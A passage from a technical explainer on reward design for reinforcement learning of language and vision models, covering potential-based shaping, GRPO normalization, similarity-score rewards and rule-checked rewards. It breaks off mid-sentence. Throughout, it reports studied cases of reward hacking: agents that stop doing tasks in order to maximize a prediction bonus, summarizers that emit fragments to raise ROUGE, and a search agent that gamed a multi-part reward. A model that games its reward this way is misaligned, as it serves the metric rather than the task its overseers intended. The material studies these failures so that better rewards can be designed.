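Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the shaping term has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the table's starting values for state s. The proof assumes the same sequence of experiences in both cases and a learner that chooses actions by the differences between Q-values, as nearly all learners do. With a table, the designer can therefore skip shaping and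 start with better estimates. Shaping may still be useful in a continuous state space, which has no such table to fill in.

### The same optimal policy but different learning

The theorem does not cover how quickly a learner finds the optimal policy. Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can make the search for a goal take exponentially long, so a poor potential can make learning slower than it would be without shaping.

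The ideal potential of each state is the return that the best policy would get from it, which in the example is 9 at s1 and 10 at s2. The steps toward the goal then have a shaped reward of exactly 0, while stepping back from s2 to s1 has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, so the learner only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew these returns would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate. For a grid in which 80% of moves succeed, Klassen describes using −(distance to the goal)/0.8 as the potential.

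A potential based on distance to the goal can mislead a learner early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* considers a map with lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by the greatest possible distance. At half that greatest distance, the potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava ends the attempt, and since the final potential must be zero, the step earns a bonus of 0.5. An ordinary step from there earns at most 0.12. The optimal policy doesn't change, because the bonuses over a whole attempt add up to the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, but early in training the learner sees a large immediate reward for dying.

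Adding 1 to the potential of every non-final state would turn the lava bonus of 0.5 into a penalty of 0.5. This would greatly change the rewards the learner first receives without changing which policy is best.

Shaping can also make policy updates more variable if the potential is too optimistic, as *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows. When an algorithm uses complete returns, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the return that follows state s, as a baseline does. For example, if a weak policy earns 0 or 1 in a one-step task and the potential is 10, the learner receives −10 or −9, and both values strongly discourage whichever action it took.

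### Potentials from a vision-language model

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a vision-language model (VLM) to supply the potential. The method, VLM-PBRS, gives the VLM pairs of images from a robot's attempts and a short description of the goal, and prompts it to pick the image closer to the goal. A network learns a score from these answers. The potential is 0.9 times the score after the score is squeezed to between 0 and 1, and it is zero in final states. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the last step still has a positive reward after the previous state's potential is subtracted.

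They tested the method on seven simulated tasks, four from Meta-World (a robot arm at a table) and three from Franka Kitchen. The VLMs were small, with 16 and 8 billion parameters, and often wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 47.7% for opening a drawer to 75.3% for a microwave task. Always choosing the image in the same position would score 49.5%. On the Meta-World tasks, the VLM chose whichever image came second at least 80% of the time.

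VLM-PBRS still learned faster than the sparse reward alone on every task, although the gain was slight on the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. On the button-press task, where the labels were 59.4% accurate, it also beat a hand-designed dense reward that used exact object positions. RL-VLM-F learns its score in a similar way but adds it directly to the sparse reward. It helped on some tasks but interfered with learning on three others, where errors in the labels created unintended incentives.

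Müller and Kudenko also replaced the VLM with a labeller of fixed accuracy and ran each setting 20 times on the door-opening task. With every label wrong, the policy learned slowly at first but still learned the task, and it ended up outperforming the policy trained with the sparse reward. They suspect that following a wrong potential still made the robot explore more. If so, some of the method's benefit may have little to do with the accuracy of the VLM's labels.

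The potential changes as new labels arrive. After each change, VLM-PBRS recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored steps, so the rewards for entering and leaving a state always use the same version of the potential. The optimal policies are the same under every version, but the network that estimates returns learned partly from older versions and needs more training to adjust.

### What GRPO does to a shaping term

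The robot experiments used soft actor-critic, which learns from individual steps, whereas GRPO usually scores whole rollouts. If there is no discounting and the final potential is zero, shaping changes the total reward of every rollout in a group by the same amount, −Φ(prompt), and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping that satisfies the theorem therefore has no effect in ordinary GRPO unless the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

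To give credit for partial progress, a designer has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. *Tev* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, does so deliberately. Its potential measures progress and equals 1 exactly when the final check passes, so any passing rollout still outscores any failing one. Among failing rollouts, those with more measured progress score higher. In a group with no success, GRPO therefore pushes the policy toward behavior that raises the potential, even if that behavior leads to a dead end.

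Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how badly this can go. The agents worked on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and predicted features of their next observation before each action. Success paid 10. The extra reward for each step was

λ × (prediction score now − prediction score at the previous step)

with λ = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1. Over an attempt these terms cancel down to the last score minus the first, so the total is never more than 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. The form resembles potential-based shaping, but the last score isn't set to zero, and the potential depends on the policy's own predictions.

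Every ALFWorld run that kept this reward under GRPO's standard normalization collapsed, with models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. By the end, the agents predicted their observations perfectly and never completed a task. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Standard GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0% |
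| Same, but ignoring groups in which every rollout failed | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, subtracting the mean but not dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, subtracting the mean only | 52.6% |

When every rollout in a group fails, the prediction reward causes most of the differences in their rewards. As in the goblin example, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these tiny differences, and it also cancels λ. Wang tried λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were always between about 7 and 9. They could be that large because the software normalized up to 200 individual steps together instead of four rollouts. The policy learned to stay where it could predict everything, so success became rarer and more groups contained only failures.

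Most rows come from a single run, so the differences among the top scores mean little, but the collapse is unmistakable. Dropping the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still gave no measurable benefit. The experiment therefore supports the safer normalization but not the prediction reward.

### Step rewards from the Lean proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A proof is a sequence of commands called tactics, and when a proof fails, Lean reports where the errors are. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into a reward for each tactic:

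- 1 if the whole proof passes
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

Kim and Yun subtract the share of the group's proofs that passed from each tactic's step reward, then add the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage on the tactic's first token, which usually names the command. If half the proofs passed, the result is +0.5 for tactics in a passing proof. In a failing proof, it is −0.55 for tactics before the error and −0.6 from the error on. Kim and Yun don't divide the step rewards by a standard deviation, so the gap between the failing-proof rewards of −0.05 and −0.1 stays small even when every proof fails.

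They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 theorems. For the one called STP-Lean, these are the shares of problems solved within 64 attempts, on competition-style problems (MiniF2F) and undergraduate mathematics (ProofNet):

| Training | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof reward only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic rewards only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
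| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

The tactic rewards added 1.3 points on MiniF2F and none on ProofNet, though they added 1.2 points on ProofNet with 32 attempts. For the other model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the gain on MiniF2F was only 0.4 points, about the size of the variation between evaluations. How the reward was assigned to tokens mattered about as much as having it. Spreading it over all of a tactic's tokens lowered STP-Lean's MiniF2F score to 57.8%, and dropping the rule that everything after the first error counts as wrong lowered it to 58.2%.

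Kim and Yun relate their scores to an ideal potential, the probability that a partial proof can still become a valid one. It would rise with each sound step and fall to zero at the first error. They don't claim that their own rewards preserve the optimal policy. For the theorem to apply, these rewards would have to be differences in a single potential over states that works for all proofs. They aren't, because the same opening tactics get 1 in a proof that later passes and −0.05 in one that later fails. Kim and Yun do show that the rewards along any one proof can be written as differences in some potential, but that is true of any list of numbers.

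Lean also checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. In one failed proof of an olympiad problem, the model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into an equation and then called a tactic that couldn't handle the remaining goal. The substitutions got the milder penalty because they were valid, even though they brought the proof no closer to completion. If someone has mistranslated a theorem into Lean, step rewards only help the model prove the wrong statement.

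### Predicted length as a potential

A designer may want a model to stop rambling without making it prefer short answers to correct ones. A direct penalty per token changes the goal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, suggest a potential instead. Their model, LenVM, predicts at every token how much text is still to come, on a scale where l remaining tokens correspond to

Φ = −(1 − γˡ)

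The value is close to −1 when the end is far away and rises to 0 at the end, as the theorem requires. With γ = 0.99 and 100 tokens remaining, a token that keeps the answer on schedule receives F = 0.01. One that brings the expected end to 50 tokens away receives about 0.24, and one that pushes it back to 150 receives about −0.14. Over the whole answer these amounts cancel, so a long correct answer remains as good as a short one.

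That holds only if the return uses the same γ as the shaping term. If training sums the rewards without discounting, each token leaves a small positive remainder of (1 − γ) × |Φ(s′)|. If the predictions are accurate after the first token, a 1,000-token answer would receive about 8.6 more than a 100-token answer to the same prompt, so a term meant to discourage rambling would encourage it.

LenVM also learns from the outputs of a particular policy, so its predictions go out of date as that policy changes. Zhang and colleagues recommend training it first and then freezing it, because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. A frozen potential may become inaccurate, but the guarantee holds even for inaccurate potentials.

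Nobody has yet shown that this works in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues tested LenVM only as a guide during text generation, where it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for hitting an exact length from 30.9 to 64.8 out of 100. On school mathematics problems with answers of about 200 tokens, it kept accuracy at about 63%, compared with 6% when a hard limit cut the answers off. The predictions clearly contain useful information about length, but we don't yet know whether they speed up training.

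### Credit for using a tool

Some vision-language models can write code to crop or enlarge an image before answering. A crop may reveal a tiny sign, change nothing, or turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a reward for the final answer doesn't separate these cases. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, make the model give a short answer just before the tool call and another after it has reasoned about the result. A fixed rule scores each answer +1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The value of the call is

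Δ = score after − score before

which is +2 for a call that fixes a wrong answer and −2 for one that spoils a right answer. TACO normalizes Δ within the group, as GRPO does with ordinary rewards, and gives it a weight of 0.15 next to the final-answer reward. A separate rule decides which parts of the rollout get credit for the final answer. If the model was already right before the call, for instance, only the earlier reasoning does.

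With a 7-billion-parameter model, TACO averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best comparable agent. On a visual search test, it took 2.3 seconds per question and that agent took 3.6, a difference Feng and colleagues attribute to fewer unnecessary tool calls. TACO also raised the underlying model's score on five of the benchmarks from 60.4% to 72.0%, but the tool credit accounts for only part of that gain because the model was also fine-tuned on selected examples.

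A narrower test replaced the difference with the sum of the two scores and kept the rest of the method. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. During training, the reward for correct answers rose quickly at first but ended below that of standard GRPO. Feng and colleagues explain that the model could raise both scores by writing its answer early in its reasoning, which the test answers then copied. Using the difference removes the gain from doing this.

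Feng and colleagues point out that Δ has the form of potential-based shaping with γ = 1, but they treat this as an argument for the design rather than a guarantee, partly because of the GRPO normalization. TACO also differs from full potential-based shaping in that it rewards only the change across the tool call. Full shaping would also reward the reasoning before the call for improving the answer, and would subtract the remaining potential at the end. Under TACO, a model that already knows the answer gets a Δ of 0, while one that first gives a wrong answer and then corrects it gets +2, so in principle a policy could gain reward by doing worse before it uses the tool.

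## Text-similarity scores as rewards for summaries and captions

Potential-based shaping assumes that the designer already has a base reward, but summaries and captions don't come with one. In the first large attempt to supply one, from about 2015 to 2019, researchers began to reward models with the automatic scores already used to evaluate machine-written text. These scores measure how closely an output resembles texts that people wrote for the same input.

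### How the scores compare texts

BLEU, the oldest of the four main scores, comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, wanted a cheap substitute for human evaluations, which could take months. Their score counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference translation. Plain precision would give full marks to "the the the the the the the" when the reference is "The cat is on the mat". BLEU therefore credits a word only as often as it occurs in any one reference, which here gives 2/7. The full score is

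BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the precision for n-grams of length n. The brevity penalty lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. At half the reference's length, it multiplies the score by about 0.37.

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) introduced a family of similar scores for summaries. They emphasise recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the summary contains. Researchers usually report F1, however, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps.

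Suppose the reference summary is "the court did not convict the minister":

| Summary | Matching words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the court did convict the minister | 6 | 6/6 | 6/7 | 0.92 |
| judges acquitted the minister | 2 | 2/4 | 2/7 | 0.36 |

The first summary is false but loses only a little for the missing "not". The second is faithful but gets credit only for "the minister". ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of words, also ranks the false summary higher, at 0.73 against 0.22. ROUGE-L gives the same scores as ROUGE-1. BLEU gives both summaries zero because neither shares a four-word run with the reference.

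Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU needs to match human judgment only on average over a whole test corpus, not on each sentence. For example, "East Asian economy" gets a low score if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but such errors tend to cancel out when researchers compare two systems on hundreds of sentences. Reinforcement learning scores each output separately. Random errors may still average out over many updates, but a policy can learn to exploit a systematic error, such as BLEU's small penalty for dropping a "not".

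Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, designed a score for captions that gives more weight to informative phrases. An n-gram's weight is its frequency in the caption multiplied by

log(number of images / number of images whose references contain the n-gram)

In a collection of 1,000 images, a word that occurs in the references for every image has a logarithm of 0, so its weight is 0. A word that occurs in the references for ten images has a logarithm of about 4.6. CIDEr then treats each caption's weights as a vector, measures the cosine similarity between the output and each reference, and averages the results over all references and over n-gram lengths of one to four words.

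Vedantam and colleagues thought models might game the score, for example by repeating high-scoring words in a long sentence. Their variant CIDEr-D, which later work used as a reward, limits the credit for repetition and penalises differences in length. A caption 6 words longer than a reference keeps 61% of its score against that reference, and one 12 words longer keeps 14%.

*SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) compares statements instead of n-grams. It uses a parser to turn captions into lists of objects, attributes and relations. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" becomes six items: girl, court, girl is young, girl is standing, court is for tennis, girl is on top of court. The score is the F1 for matching items, and synonyms count as matches. "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" matches none of the six, so its SPICE score against this caption is 0, but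 its ROUGE-1 is 0.63 because both captions contain words such as "standing on top of a".

SPICE also matched human judgments much more closely than CIDEr or BLEU did. Anderson and colleagues compared each metric's scores for 15 systems in a 2015 captioning competition, and for human captions, with how often people rated the captions as good as a human's or better. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU with n-grams of up to four words.

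None of these scores uses the image or the article itself. A caption gets no credit for correctly mentioning a dog in the background if no reference mentions the dog, and the extra words can lower its score.

### Self-critical sequence training

Captioning models at the time learned by imitation. Given an image and the first words of a human caption, the model learned to assign a high probability to the next human word. In use, however, the model has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, which were not part of its training. This problem is called exposure bias. Imitation also doesn't directly optimise the score that researchers use to evaluate captions. Ordinary gradient methods can't be applied directly to that score, because counts of matching words aren't differentiable. A policy gradient avoids this problem because it only needs the score of a finished caption, not the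 score's derivative.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, first trained a model by imitation and then repeated these steps:

1. The model samples a caption, choosing each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. The model writes a second caption greedily, always choosing the most probable word.
3. A program calculates the CIDEr score of both captions against the human references.
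4. The sampled caption's score minus the greedy caption's score becomes the advantage for every word in the sampled caption.

The greedy caption's score is the baseline, as the group average is in GRPO, so the method needs no second network to predict the reward. If the sampled caption scores 1.2 and the greedy one 0.9, the advantage is +0.3 and the update makes the sampled words more likely. A sampled score of 0.7 would instead give an advantage of −0.2 and make those words less likely.

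On the official test server for COCO, a collection of photographs with human captions, the best CIDEr score rose from 104.9 to 114.7 (on a scale that multiplies CIDEr by 100). The new score came from an ensemble of four models, so the reward doesn't explain the whole difference. In a fairer comparison, a single model's score rose from 90.9 after imitation to 106.3 after training on CIDEr. A stronger model scored about 98 after imitation, 110.4 with a plain policy gradient and 113.8 with the self-critical method, so most of the gain came from training on CIDEr rather than from the self-critical baseline.

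Rennie and colleagues also trained the first of these models on other scores, including METEOR, which matches synonyms and word stems as well as exact words:

| Training | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| CIDEr reward | **106.3** | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| BLEU reward | 94.4 | **33.2** | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 97.7 | 31.6 | **55.4** | 24.5 |
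| METEOR reward | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | **25.9** |

Training with each score as the reward gave the best result on that score. Training with METEOR lowered the other three scores below their levels before reinforcement learning, although all four are supposed to measure caption quality. CIDEr was the most useful reward because it raised all four scores.

The captions themselves sometimes improved too. For a photograph of a boat in an unusual place, an ensemble trained by imitation wrote "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After training on CIDEr, the same type of ensemble wrote "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". But simpler models failed on this image with either kind of training.

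### High scores and unreadable summaries

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) applied the self-critical method to summarizing news articles, with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. The raters didn't know which model had written which summary.

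| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | **41.16** | **39.08** | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | **7.04** | **7.45** |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest ratings from people on both questions. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button began well but broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. ROUGE has no term for grammar, so a fragment can raise the score if enough of its words match the reference. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

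Their remedy was to keep imitating human summaries during reinforcement learning. Training minimised

w × reward loss + (1 − w) × imitation loss

with w = 0.9984. The two losses differ greatly in size, so this weight doesn't mean that imitation hardly mattered. The imitation term does a job similar to that of the KL penalty, but it pulls the model toward human-written text instead of toward an earlier version of itself.

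The mixture kept only part of the gain in ROUGE but produced the summaries people liked best. Those summaries were still unreliable. In the racing example, the mixed model wrote "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is grammatical but makes no sense as an account of the article. Greater fluency can make such errors harder to notice.

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite!*, found an even larger drop in readability. With a ROUGE-L reward, their summarizer's ROUGE-1 score rose from 42.24 to 45.62, but three raters who read summaries of 50 articles scored its readability at 2.14 out of 10, down from 7.07. The summaries often started sensibly and became meaningless as they went on. All the reward-trained models in the paper also had an imitation term, so adding one doesn't guarantee readable text.

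They also reanalysed the human ratings from the earlier experiment and found that ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. With correlations this weak, a policy could easily raise its ROUGE-1 score without making its summaries more readable or relevant.

### A reward that people preferred for captions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, used SPICE as the reward for captions and got long, repetitive sentences, even though SPICE correlates highly with human ratings. For a photograph of a fire engine, the model wrote "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street" and kept repeating the bus and the street until the caption was cut off.

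The correlation had been measured on captions from existing systems, which were mostly fluent. A score could rank those well without measuring fluency, but once a model trained on it, nothing kept the captions fluent. Anderson and colleagues had anticipated this risk and suggested adding a fluency measure where captions might not be well formed. After their failure, Liu and colleagues distinguished two requirements: good captions should get high scores, and only good captions should. SPICE met the first but not the second, which matters more for a reward because training searches for high scores.

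Their solution, SPIDEr, gives equal weight to SPICE and CIDEr. SPICE checks the content, and CIDEr favours phrases that people actually use. To test it, they asked three people to rate each caption for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and counted the share that were at least okay:

- With imitation only, 38% of captions passed.
- All the models trained with rewards did significantly better than that.
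- SPIDEr did 4 percentage points better than a weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, even though the mix led to higher results on all of those standard scores.
- In a separate check, 87% of human-written captions passed.

Human raters judged that these rewards improved captions, whereas ROUGE alone made summaries worse. Part of the reason may be that a caption is one short sentence with about five references, while a news summary has several sentences and only one reference. Vedantam and colleagues measured how often ROUGE-1 agreed with people about which of two captions was closer to the human consensus, and found 63% agreement with one reference and 77% with five.

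### Rewards for important and supported content

Other researchers kept ROUGE but tried to correct its flaws. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) noted that ROUGE treats all words as equally important. For their saliency reward, they trained a network on a reading-comprehension dataset to predict which words in a sentence would be the answer to an important question. They then used the network's probabilities to weight words in the ROUGE calculation, so a matching name could count for more than a matching "the".

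Their entailment reward addresses mistakes like the missing "not". A classifier estimates the probability that each sentence of the summary follows logically from the reference summary, and the reward is

average probability × (length of summary / length of reference)

The length factor prevents very short sentences from getting misleadingly high rewards. But it has no upper limit, so a summary twice as long as the reference, with an average probability of 0.5, earns as much as a fully supported summary of the reference's length. The classifier compares the summary with the reference rather than the article, so a true statement that the reference leaves out may get no credit. Pasunuru and Bansal tried using the article instead and got worse results, probably because their classifier had been trained on much shorter texts.

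They alternated between the two rewards from one batch to the next, which avoided having to choose mixing weights, and kept an imitation term throughout. On 100 articles, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of an earlier model by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability, with the rest tied. The earlier model came from another research group and wasn't trained with these methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards. Their own ROUGE-trained model had an average entailment score of 28.23%, and the entailment reward raised it only to 28.98%. The saliency reward had a clearer effect, raising the share of the reference's important words that appeared in the summary from 28.80% to 30.86%.

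Scialom and colleagues reduced the dependence on references. Their method makes questions by hiding names in sentences of the article, and a question-answering model predicts each name from the summary alone. The reward combines the accuracy and confidence of its answers with ROUGE-L. The confidence score correlated with human ratings at 0.33 for readability and 0.31 for relevance, well above ROUGE. Training with the combined reward raised relevance from 5.82 to 6.21 and left readability almost unchanged at 6.96. Further training on the unlabelled test articles raised relevance to 6.80. But because the questions test only names, a summary with the right minister and the wrong verdict could still score well.

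### Where similarity scores survive

For open-ended text, rewards learned from people's judgments have largely replaced similarity scores, and many tasks with a definite answer now use fixed rules to check the output. Some recipes still include similarity to a reference as a minor reward term, such as LamPO's bonus for wrong answers that resemble a reference solution. The older similarity scores also remain common for evaluation. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, uses CIDEr to assess descriptions of traffic scenes.

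In captioning research, CIDEr has also survived as a reward. Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, replaced the self-critical method with GRPO, sampling five captions per image and adding a KL penalty. These are the results on COCO:

| Training | CIDEr | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 84.3 | 16.4 |
| Self-critical, 20 passes through the data | 97.6 | 16.4 |
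| GRPO, 5 passes through the data | 100.0 | 17.1 |

Liang used a small model, and its final score is below the 106.3 that Rennie and colleagues reported for a single model in 2016, so the experiment compares algorithms but doesn't set a record. GRPO was also more stable than self-critical training, which occasionally collapsed. CIDEr rarely gives two different captions exactly the same score, so most groups provide a training signal. But as with the goblin reward, GRPO can magnify a trivial difference, such as one lucky phrase.

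Both algorithms raised CIDEr, the score they trained on, far more than SPICE. On Flickr8k, a smaller set of photographs, self-critical training raised CIDEr from 34.2 to 36.6, while SPICE fell from 10.9 to 10.6. GRPO raised CIDEr to 38.3 and SPICE to 11.1. Liang's comparison relies on automatic scores, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer the new captions.

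## Rewards checked by rule in language and vision tasks

If a task has a definite answer, a short program can check the model's answer directly. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward because a fixed rule computes it from a known answer, a set of tests or an annotated image. A similarity score, by contrast, gives credit to a wrong answer that shares words with the right one.

*DeepSeek-R1* used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, and much later work copied this approach. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a program can find it and compare it with the known answer. The DeepSeek researchers did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because they had observed that policies hack such models during large-scale training.

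### Matching answers and running code

A checker can make mistakes both in finding the model's answer and in comparing it with the known one. If the known answer is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a character-by-character comparison marks it wrong. For a task where a model names the species in a photograph, *TARS* (Park, Kim and Ro, 2026) converts both labels to lower case and removes separators before comparing them, so "Blue_Jay" matches "blue jay". It gives zero reward to an answer it can't parse.

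A stricter check isn't always a better reward. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, trained a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on two kinds of questions. Some were about rotated, blurred or darkened images, which the model could repair by writing code, and others required web searches. The reward for the final answer was either 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, or the F1 score for shared words. These are averages over three runs:

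| Reward | Image repair: exact matches | Web search: exact matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| F1 | 35.0% | 55.3% |

Training with F1 as the reward produced more exact matches than training with exact match as the reward. F1 scores a near miss higher than a complete miss, so GRPO can learn from a group even when none of its answers is perfect. The answers here are short, but a long summary scored with ROUGE can have high word overlap even if it is missing a "not".

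The reward for programming tasks usually comes from unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Any correct program passes, however it is written, but so does a program that gives the right output only on the tested inputs.

Liu and colleagues compared several rewards for the image-repair code:

| Reward for the code | F1 of the final answers |
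| --- | --- |
| No training | 32.1 |
| None | 35.6 |
| 1 for any code in a code block | 50.7 |
| 1 for code that runs | 51.3 |
| Similarity to a reference program | 28.4 |

Rewarding similarity to a reference program made the model worse than it was before training, probably because it penalized programs that worked but looked different. The two lenient rewards did about equally well, since 98.5% of the model's code ran anyway.

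However, neither lenient reward checks whether the code does the right thing to the image. Liu and colleagues score each turn separately, so the turn that contains the code gets no credit for the answer it leads to. The reward therefore doesn't favour turning an upside-down image the right way. The trained model chose the intended type of repair in 86% of its programs overall, but in only 68% of those for upside-down images.

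### Format, length and repetition

A format reward is a bonus for putting the reasoning and answer where the checker reads them. Under GRPO, it loses its effect once the model has learned the format, because every rollout in the group then gets the same bonus. Park and colleagues omit it because their model had already learned the format from examples.

The simplest length penalty subtracts a small amount per token, which can backfire on hard questions. Suppose the penalty is 0.0002 per token and all four answers in a group are wrong, three with 200 tokens and one with 100. Their rewards are −0.04, −0.04, −0.04 and −0.02, so GRPO gives the shortest wrong answer an advantage of +1.73, and the model learns to give up quickly. *PointRL* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rate but doesn't let the total reward fall below zero, so all four answers would get 0 and the group would have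 no effect.

A repetition penalty can count the three-word sequences that have already appeared in the output. "The cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" has seven such sequences, four of which are repeats, so a penalty proportional to the share of repeats would be 4/7 of its maximum. This method also penalizes intentional repetition, such as a song's chorus, because it can't distinguish it from a model stuck in a loop.

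### Earning the easy terms

Designers usually add rewards for easier goals, such as tags, brevity and a cited source, to the reward for a correct answer. A policy can then raise its total by improving only on the easier goals. Suppose a correct answer is worth 0.5 and the easier goals are together worth another 0.5. A policy that is right 30% of the time and earns half of the easy points on average scores 0.40, while one that is right only 20% of the time but earns all of the easy points scores 0.60.

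| Policy | Accuracy | Sum of the terms | Easy terms count only if correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 30% | 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40 | 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 |
| Hasty | 20% | 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

The last column assumes that the careful policy earns the easy points equally often on right and wrong answers. When the rewards are summed, training favours the hasty policy. DeepSeek's equal weights for correctness and format probably did less harm because using the correct tags doesn't make it harder to answer correctly, whereas keeping answers short or limiting searches can.

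*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. After a search agent hacked a reward with five added components, Verma fixed the reward with a correctness gate, which makes the other terms depend on whether the answer is right. The last column of the table shows the simplest version of this gate, and Verma uses a smoother one.

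With the simple gate, a wrong answer can never outscore a right one. But the gate doesn't guarantee that the most accurate policy scores highest. If the careful policy were right only 25% of the time, it would score about 0.19, and the hasty one would outscore it again. A strict gate also makes the reward sparse again, since every wrong answer gets zero.

Verma doesn't recommend dropping the extra terms. A search agent trained only on the F1 of its answers collapsed, while one trained with several rewards did not, and agents without rewards for their behaviour made far too many tool calls. These results come from one practitioner with one or a few GPUs, so they are useful warnings but weak evidence about larger models.

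### Normalizing each reward separately

Summing the rewards also loses information that GRPO could use. When the other three answers in a group fail on both tags and correctness, an answer with only the tags right gets the same advantage (+1.73) as one with both right. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) calls this reward collapse.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalizing each reward within the group before adding them:

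A = (format reward − its mean) / its standard deviation + (correctness reward − its mean) / its standard deviation

The answer with only the tags correct still gets +1.73, but the one with both correct now gets +3.46. A final rescaling over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds more rewards. On a tool-calling task, GDPO reached higher format and correctness rewards than GRPO, and correctness kept improving throughout training. *APE* (2026) applies the same method to image generation, where a vision-language model scores each picture on several criteria.

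GDPO makes the signal finer but doesn't prioritize correctness. If one answer in a group is correct but lacks the tags, and the other three are wrong but have them, the correct answer gets +1.73 for correctness and −1.73 for format, while each wrong answer gets −0.58 and +0.58. Every total is zero, as it would be under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any weights the designer gave the rewards, so a format bonus of 0.1 counts as much as a correctness reward of 1 unless the weights are applied after the division. Verma tried GDPO too and calls it "the per-channel idea that failed".

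### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy after training doesn't show that the reward caused it. In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, most of the gain disappeared on the AIME 2025 competition.

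Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, so one would expect the updates to cancel. Researchers disagree about why they didn't:

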